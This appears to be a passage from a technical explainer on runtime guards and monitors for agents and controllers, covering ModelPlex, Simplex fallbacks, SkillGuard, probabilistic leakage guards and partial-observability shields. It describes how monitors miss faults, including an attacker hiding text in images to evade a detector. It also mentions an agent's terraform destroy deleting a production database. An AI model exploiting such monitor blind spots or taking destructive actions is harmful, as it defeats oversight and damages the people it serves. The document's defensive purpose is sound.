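| The controller requests 3 litres per second | At most 2 | Use the fallback |
| It requests 1, and the reading after 2 seconds is 8 | 8 | Continue |
| It requests 1, and the reading after 2 seconds is 8.6 | 8 | Use the fallback |
| It requests 1, and the next reading comes after 3 seconds | A reading within 2 seconds | Use the fallback |

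In the third row the tank is still well below its limit, but water is coming in that the model doesn't account for. The proof no longer applies, so the guard switches to a safe action such as draining the tank. Mitsch and Platzer reject the simpler test of checking only whether the water has passed 10 litres, because that test would first fail when the tank had already overflowed.

A person writing the formula for a tank by hand could easily make a mistake. The model's program resets its timer to zero in each cycle, so someone might require *t* = 0, forgetting that the timer then runs. Mitsch and Platzer instead use a theorem prover to derive the formula. They start with the claim that some run of the model leads from the earlier reading to the later one. The prover can't prove this for every pair of readings, because some pairs are impossible in the model. It simplifies the claim until only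 arithmetic remains, and that arithmetic becomes the test. The prover also produces a proof that the model allows any pair of readings that passes.

The resulting guarantee is that every observed state is safe if the starting state meets the model's conditions and every pair of successive readings passes.

### A fallback needs room to work

ModelPlex fits into an older design called the Simplex architecture, in which an experimental controller normally runs the machine and a simpler, highly reliable one can take over. According to Mitsch and Platzer, Simplex switches to the simpler controller when the experimental one breaks its specification or misses a deadline, and related designs assume that the machine behaves as the model predicts. ModelPlex also switches when the machine stops matching the model.

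The guard has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 45 metres ahead, braking now leaves 5 metres to spare. If the guard checks twice a second and waits for the next check, the car travels another 10 metres and can no longer stop in time. The guard therefore has to act now, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. ReGuard learned from simulated outcomes to estimate the same thing, whether the agent could still avoid failure.

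Comparing successive readings isn't enough for this purpose, because it detects a deviation only after the step is over. Mitsch and Platzer add a "prediction monitor", which tests each command before it takes effect and allows for the worst deviation that the designers consider possible. In the tank, if the real flow can exceed the requested flow by up to δ, the command has to satisfy

*x* + (*f* + δ)ε ≤ *m*.

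With δ = 0.5, the highest permitted flow falls from 2 to 1.5 litres per second. Even if the extra water arrives, the tank holds at most 10 litres at the next reading, when the fallback can take over.

The fallback's safety proof comes from the same model. If the guard finds that the water isn't following the model, opening the drain may not lower the level either, because an inlet valve could have jammed open, for example. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how far the real machine can depart from the model. Without one, no controller can guarantee safety, and the guard can only react as early as possible.

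Mitsch and Platzer demonstrated the method in a simulation of the tank. Four seconds into the run, the controller requested too much water and the guard drained the tank instead. A small extra inflow occurred between seconds 12 and 14, and the guard detected it at second 14 by comparing readings. A guard that checked only the controller's commands would have missed it. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. They also derived monitors for models of cars, trains and a robot, but they report only the tank simulation, so the evidence for ModelPlex is mostly mathematical.

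### Sensor error and unseen changes

An exact test would fail constantly on a real tank, because no sensor is perfect. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build expected errors into the model. Let *x*ₛ be the measured amount of water, which may differ from the true amount by up to *u*. The real flow may be up to *d* times the requested one, and the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction *c*. The highest permitted flow becomes

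*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*ₛ − *u*)(1 − *c*)/(*d*ε).

If the sensor reads 6 litres but can be wrong by 0.5 litres, the flow can be 10% too high, and the clock can be 5% slow, then the limit is 3.5 × 0.95/2.2, or about 1.5 litres per second. The limit with perfect equipment was 2 litres per second, so the controller has to fill the tank more slowly to keep the guarantee.

Tolerance also hides some faults. The test now passes if any combination of permitted errors could explain the readings. In this version of the model, the tank may lose water at any speed, since a leak can't cause an overflow. Suppose the sensor gets stuck at 6 litres. The controller requests 1.5 litres per second, and two seconds later the sensor still reads 6 instead of 9. A leak would explain that, so the step passes and the controller adds another 3 litres. This brings the total to 12 litres, and the tank overflows. The proof is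 still correct, but it holds only if the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 litres.

Some changes happen between readings. If two readings taken 2 seconds apart both show 9 litres, the water could have risen above 10 and fallen again in the meantime. Only a limit on how fast the volume can change rules this out. If the net flow is never more than 0.5 litres per second in either direction, the tank can't have held more than 9.5 litres between the readings.

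Business records seldom have such a limit, but a shop could create one by reserving 75 units of the cap for the agent and 25 for clerks. The agent's guard could then ignore the clerks' refunds as long as the clerks' own system enforced their share. But the shop would refuse some customers a proper refund because one share had run out while the other had not.

Later work has reduced how much of the software people have to trust without proof. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a proof checker, itself proved correct, for proofs exported from Mitsch and Platzer's theorem prover. But a proof checker cannot establish that a level sensor is accurate.

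### Contracts that were right when somebody wrote them

A tool's contract can become wrong even if nobody edits it, for example when the company that runs the tool renames a field or changes a default. A guard can check for such changes while the agent isn't using the tool. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* for skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse for tasks such as deploying a website. A skill may depend on a particular web address, software version or login method.

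SkillGuard uses pattern matching and a language model to find these details. It labels each one operational if the procedure relies on it, or incidental if it appears only in something like a comment or an example. It then monitors the operational ones. For example, the release of an incompatible version 3 of a program may break a skill if its installation command specifies version 2.1, but the release probably doesn't matter if version 2.1 appears only in a link to a tutorial.

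The label greatly reduces false alarms. A simpler monitor that checked every address and version raised an alarm in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases, including 250 where a value had changed but the skill still worked.

In the main test, SkillGuard received a description of each change and had to decide whether it affected the skill. With the best of five language models, every alarm was correct and SkillGuard found 76% of the harmful changes, but with the weakest it found only 24%. Fan and colleagues then ran a harder and more realistic test, in which SkillGuard had to discover changes by checking live sources such as software registries. Of 49 real skills, 22 had been labelled out of date beforehand. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22 (55%). Reviewers later decided that the other two alarms were also correct.

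A guard's tool contracts are usually more structured than these skills, so the important details should be easier to find. But the changes SkillGuard detected best aren't the ones that matter most to a guard. With the best model, it found all the changed addresses and version numbers but only 60% to 67% of changes to settings, data formats and outdated functions. For example, a refund tool might start refunding shipping charges too, but keep the same address and version, and no registry would list the change.

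Naming a stale assumption makes it easier to repair. Language models fixed 78% of outdated skills in one attempt when SkillGuard identified the failed assumption, compared with 10% when they knew only that the skill was out of date. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't show that the skill works. Before a guard relies on a repaired contract, somebody should at least run the tool on test data.

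### When the check comes too late

The earlier case of a refund tool that also returns 15 units of shipping shows how the timing of a check affects what it can prevent. Suppose the payment company has just added the shipping refund and the guard's contract doesn't yet include it. The ledger is at 60, the cap is 100, and the agent proposes a refund of 30.

| When the guard checks | What it can find | What happens |
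|---|---|---|
| Between uses | The change, if the company published it somewhere the guard looks | The guard holds refunds until somebody corrects the contract |
| Before the refund | A ledger total of 60, which is correct | The guard predicts 90 and allows the refund |
| After the refund | A ledger total of 105 instead of 90 | The guard halts, with the total already 5 over the cap |

Re-reading the ledger before the refund doesn't help, because the record is accurate and the effect model is wrong. The check afterwards finds the error only after the customer has received the money, but it prevents the same error in later refunds.

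If other people use the same ledger, the guard should check the entry for this refund. If it compared only totals, it could attribute a clerk's refund to the tool.

Checking afterwards works well for reversible actions. If an agent edits a document and the company keeps the old version, the company can recover from a failed postcondition in a few minutes. If the agent has emailed a confidential report, the company can only learn what went wrong. For irreversible actions, the guard has to test the contract on something less important first. The shop could run the refund tool on a test order each morning, and the extra 15 units would appear there before any customer received them. Fan and colleagues treat a trial run of the whole procedure as the best detection possible, but it requires a complete environment.

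A postcondition can also hold after a disastrous action. The postcondition of `terraform destroy` is that the listed resources no longer exist. When Grigorev's agent ran the command, the list included the production database, so a postcondition check would have passed after the database was deleted.

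## Guards that act on uncertain facts

A proof can show what follows from a guard's facts, but many of those facts are guesses. A detector may estimate a 45% chance that a file contains personal data, and a refund request that timed out may or may not have gone through. Many agent guards choose one answer to such questions before they apply their rules. In *MENTOR* (2026), for example, a language model converts text from the session into structured events, and ordinary code then applies the rules as if those events were certain.

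A guard can instead represent uncertainty about the environment, either as probabilities or as a list of possible states. This is still unusual for language-model agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study of probabilistic safety.

### What separate thresholds miss

Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent about to send text to an outside service. The text draws on two earlier user messages, and the policy blocks the call if either is sensitive. A classifier estimates the probability of being sensitive at 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. A guard that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message clears both and allows the call.

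But the policy depends on the chance that at least one message is sensitive, and this varies with how the two are connected.

| Connection between the messages | Chance that at least one is sensitive |
|---|---|
| The second is sensitive only if the first is | 0.45 |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 |
| They are never both sensitive | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

If nobody knows the connection, the chance could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' guard allows a call only if the highest possible value is within a set limit. Here that value is 0.70, so the guard blocks the call if the limit is 0.5.

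Using the worst case may be too strict here. The first message contains unreleased revenue figures and the second is a request to use them in a press release, so if one is sensitive, the other probably is too, and the true chance may be close to 0.45. If a designer specifies that the two facts tend to occur together, the worst case falls to 0.59, which is still over the limit.

### Carrying doubt through a session

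The guard also calculates how each tool call changes these probabilities. In another of the paper's examples, an agent redacts a.txt, combines the result with b.txt, copies the combined file and prepares to send it to a vendor. The probability that a file is sensitive is 0.9 for a.txt and 0.2 for b.txt, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

1. **Redact.** The new file is sensitive only if a.txt was sensitive and the redaction failed. The chance of both can't exceed the smaller of the two, so it is at most 0.1.
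2. **Combine.** The combined file is sensitive if either part is. This chance can't exceed the sum, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.
3. **Copy.** The copy has the same chance as the original, at most 0.3.

If all three facts were independent, the chance would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A guard that blocks at 0.3 or above would therefore block the email if it used the worst-case calculation, but allow it if it assumed independence.

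The difference is much larger if the agent redacts the same file twice. If the two attempts fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that misses a customer's name once will probably miss it again, and if it always does, the chance stays at 0.1.

### Where the error rates come from

To estimate how often the redaction tool fails, an engineer runs it on files with known contents and counts the failures. A low count could be luck, so the guard uses an upper confidence limit. For *k* failures in *N* tests, the 95% limit is the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time:

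Σ (*N* choose *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*.

With 2 failures in 100 tests, the measured rate is 2% but the limit is 6.2%. With 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the measured rate is the same and the limit falls to 2.9%.

The limit allows for luck in the sample, but not for later changes. If the company started storing scanned contracts this week, last month's failure rate on typed documents is weak evidence of how often the detector will fail on the scans. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two such changes for machines that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. Applied to files, the first is that the detector may meet a larger share of sensitive files than it did in testing. This does no harm if the engineer measured its error rates separately for sensitive and clean files. The second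 is that the detector may make more errors on each kind of file, in which case the limits are wrong. Regularly rerunning the test on recent files would help to catch this.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't influence when a tool fails. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads outside documents. An attacker who discovers that a detector ignores text in images can use an image every time, which makes the detector's average error rate irrelevant.

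### A faster calculation that errs on the safe side

To find the exact worst case, the guard has to check every combination of true and false for all the facts in the session, including the intermediate ones. That means 64 combinations for the six facts in the file example and about a trillion for a session with 40 facts.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues' faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 40 facts, that is 40 single probabilities and 780 pair probabilities. Pairs are enough to express the rules because any rule can be rewritten, by adding intermediate facts, so that each result depends on at most two other facts.

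The method searches every set of single and pair probabilities that a real probability distribution could produce, along with some that no real distribution could. Its maximum is therefore never below the exact worst case, so if the maximum is within the limit, the exact worst case is too. The approximation can add false blocks but no false admissions, provided that the error rates are right and the rules describe the tools correctly.

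The researchers tested this on recorded sessions from two benchmarks: 197 sessions of shell commands from Intercode and 377 sessions of tool calls from ATBench. They left out sessions with more than 12 input facts and rules because they needed the exact answer for comparison. The table gives the results for a limit of 0.5.

| Method | Violations blocked, Intercode | Correct blocks, Intercode | Violations blocked, ATBench | Correct blocks, ATBench |
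|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Random sampling that assumes independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case solver | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| The faster method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Praline took 1.0 seconds on average for Intercode and 7.2 for ATBench, while the other method took 0.22 and 0.30 seconds. On six more complicated tasks, which analysed cryptographic software, Praline was faster, at 0.33 seconds against 1.9.

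These scores measure how well each method matches the exact calculation. They aren't evidence about real leaks, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and counted an action as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was over the limit. Any method that assumes independence will miss some violations under that definition.

Assuming that facts are independent can also make a guard too strict. In one test with a limit of 0.2, the input files tended to be sensitive together. Only 60.6% of the sampling method's blocks were correct, compared with 98.2% for the faster method, which had information about this correlation.

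Long sessions are harder to handle because uncertainty accumulates. If an agent combines ten files that each have a 0.1 chance of being sensitive, the chance that the result is sensitive is 0.65 if the files are independent, but could be as high as 1.0 if they are not. After enough files, the guard will block every outgoing message, much as happens with fixed labels because of label creep. The guard could then ask the user, as Sentinel's rules require when a fact is unknown, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause approval fatigue.

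Small risks at each step add up over a session, as prediction errors do. Scarbro and Mangal required each step to be safe with probability 0.95, which guaranteed only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. But in their simulations of one task, 66% to 73% of runs avoided failure.

### Keeping every possible state

When nobody can supply probabilities, a guard can list every state that fits what it has observed and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose an order goes from paid to packed to shipped, moving forward by at most one stage an hour. The guard saw at 9:00 that the order was paid. By 11:00 all three states are possible.

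| Proposed action | If paid | If packed | If shipped | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the customer a general update | Safe | Safe | Safe | Allow |
| Cancel the order | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Hold |
| Change the delivery address | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Hold |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues built such a guard, called a shield, for programs that learn by trial and error. After each action, the shield lists every state the action could have led to, then removes those that couldn't have produced the latest observation. This is a Bayes filter without the probabilities. The shield also rejects an action that is harmless now but could leave the program with no safe way to continue.

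In six simulated tasks, a program learning without the shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, but never broke it with the shield. Programs that received the list of possible states but had no shield still made unsafe choices, so giving an agent that information isn't enough to prevent them. Calculating a shield took under three minutes, even for a task with almost 6,000 states.

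### When the rules omit a possibility

The zero in that test depends on the shield's rules about how states can change. Carr and colleagues prove that, when the goal is to avoid bad states, the rules must include every change that can happen, though they may also include changes that never do. An extra change makes the shield block safe actions, and a missing one can make it allow unsafe actions.

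Suppose a clerk can pack and ship an urgent order within an hour, but the guard's rules don't include this. The clerk does so at 9:30. At 10:00 the guard's list of possible states contains only "paid" and "packed", so it allows a cancellation, although the order has already shipped. The guard has no indication that the true state is no longer on its list. Confirming that the customer has paid wouldn't reveal the error, because the answer is yes in every state.

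Now suppose every shipped order has a tracking number and no other order does. If the guard checks and finds a number, it has to remove both "paid" and "packed" from its list of possible states, which leaves the list empty. The order must be in some state, so there is an error in the rules, the starting state or the reading, but the guard can't tell which. It should hold the cancellation and rebuild the list from a full read of the order. If some states remain on the list, that doesn't prove the list is right, since they may all be wrong.

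A guard that allows for more possibilities takes longer to rule them all out. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa, 2024) simulates a boat whose right thruster drops to 20% of its normal effectiveness after 20 seconds. The method keeps a range of values that could explain the boat's movement and reports a fault when the range is empty. It detected the fault at 20.56 seconds with a tight range and at 21 seconds with a looser one. When the calculation ignored sensor noise, the range also became empty several times on a healthy boat. An empty range therefore proves a fault only if the guard has allowed for all normal errors.

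### The price of keeping unlikely states

The shop could add urgent shipping to the rules. The guard would then hold any cancellation requested an hour after the last reading, even if clerks ship only one order in 10,000 that quickly. Because a list of possible states doesn't include their probabilities, the guard would handle a 0.01% chance that the order has shipped the same way as a 49% chance.

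Scarbro and Mangal propose a compromise, in which the guard keeps a range for each state's probability. In a version of their numerical example, a file has a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of being clean. A detector reports "clean" for 70% to 90% of clean files and 20% to 40% of sensitive ones. After such a report, the lowest possible chance that the file is clean is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

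and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only for a clean file, the guard allows it when the required chance is 0.5 and blocks it when the required chance is 0.6.

They compared this with other shields in simulation. A run could fail, finish safely or get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The table covers TaxiNet, in which an aircraft uses a camera to taxi, and Obstacle, a maze in which 50 states produce only three observations. Each shield used the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

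| What the shield keeps | TaxiNet, failed | TaxiNet, stuck | Obstacle, failed | Obstacle, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability per state | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| A range of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Every possible state | Not applicable | Almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |

The shield that kept every possible state was almost useless on both tasks. Keeping a range instead of a single probability reduced failures, but it also lowered the share of Obstacle runs that finished safely from 32% to 14%. The range method was also hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times slower than the simplest shields and was impractical on the two largest tasks.

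Clear observations made more difference than the choice of shield. On CartPole, a balancing task in which each observation almost identifies the state, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield that could run, at its best setting. Carr and colleagues' shield had also worked on their own version of Obstacle, which had less noisy observations than Scarbro and Mangal's version. There, a program that chose randomly among the permitted moves reached the goal in about 47 steps.

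### Filling gaps in a log

A guard also becomes less certain when it misses events. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) studies monitors that skip some events to save computing time. Its method learns a statistical model of the system from complete logs and uses it to estimate what happened in the gaps. In the paper's illustrative model of a Mars rover, a command sent to an instrument produces a result at the next step with probability 0.93, and 97% of results are successes. If the monitor misses that step, it estimates a 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90 probability that the command succeeded.

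The researchers tested the method on simulated rover logs with 47% of the events removed, using the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. The estimated chance of compliance differed from the actual share by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 31 when the monitor ignored the gaps. But the researchers used the complete logs to work out which command each missing event belonged to, which a real monitor couldn't do.

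Computing the estimate also takes time. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), a follow-up, reports that the calculation often took more than ten times as long as monitoring the events would have. A probability of 0.90 is also only a best estimate, and the true risk could be higher. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) makes this criticism of such methods in general. The lack of a guarantee matters more for a guard that is about to allow a deletion than for an audit of old logs.

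### Choosing what to read

One reading can remove most of the uncertainty if its possible results separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. In the order example, the agent wants to cancel at 11:00, when all three states are possible.

| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the customer paid? | Impossible in all three states | Paid, packed or shipped: hold |
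| Has the warehouse packed the order? | Paid: allow | Packed or shipped: hold |
| Does the order have a tracking number? | Paid or packed: allow | Shipped: block |

The guard can always tell from the tracking number whether the agent may cancel the order, although it may not learn the order's exact state. For an address change, the guard should instead check whether the order has been packed. Whether either query is worth making depends on the loss it could prevent, as with approvals that expire.

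Carr and colleagues' Evade task works in a similar way. An agent has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot that it often can't see, and it can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked moves to the south and east because the robot might have been there. The agent scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be. Monitors that skip events can also reduce their uncertainty by making an extra observation. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes later work in which a monitor sometimes takes a low-overhead reading of part of the program's state at the end of a gap.

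Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, found that an agent penalized for each measurement can take fewer of them when its model is uncertain. They propose a correction that adds only a bounded penalty. A guard's designer could also require a reading before any irreversible action that isn't safe in every state on the list.

The guard's logic also has to reflect what each answer rules out. If the carrier issues tracking numbers up to an hour after collection, an order without one may still have shipped. Similarly, a refund missing from the ledger may still be in progress.
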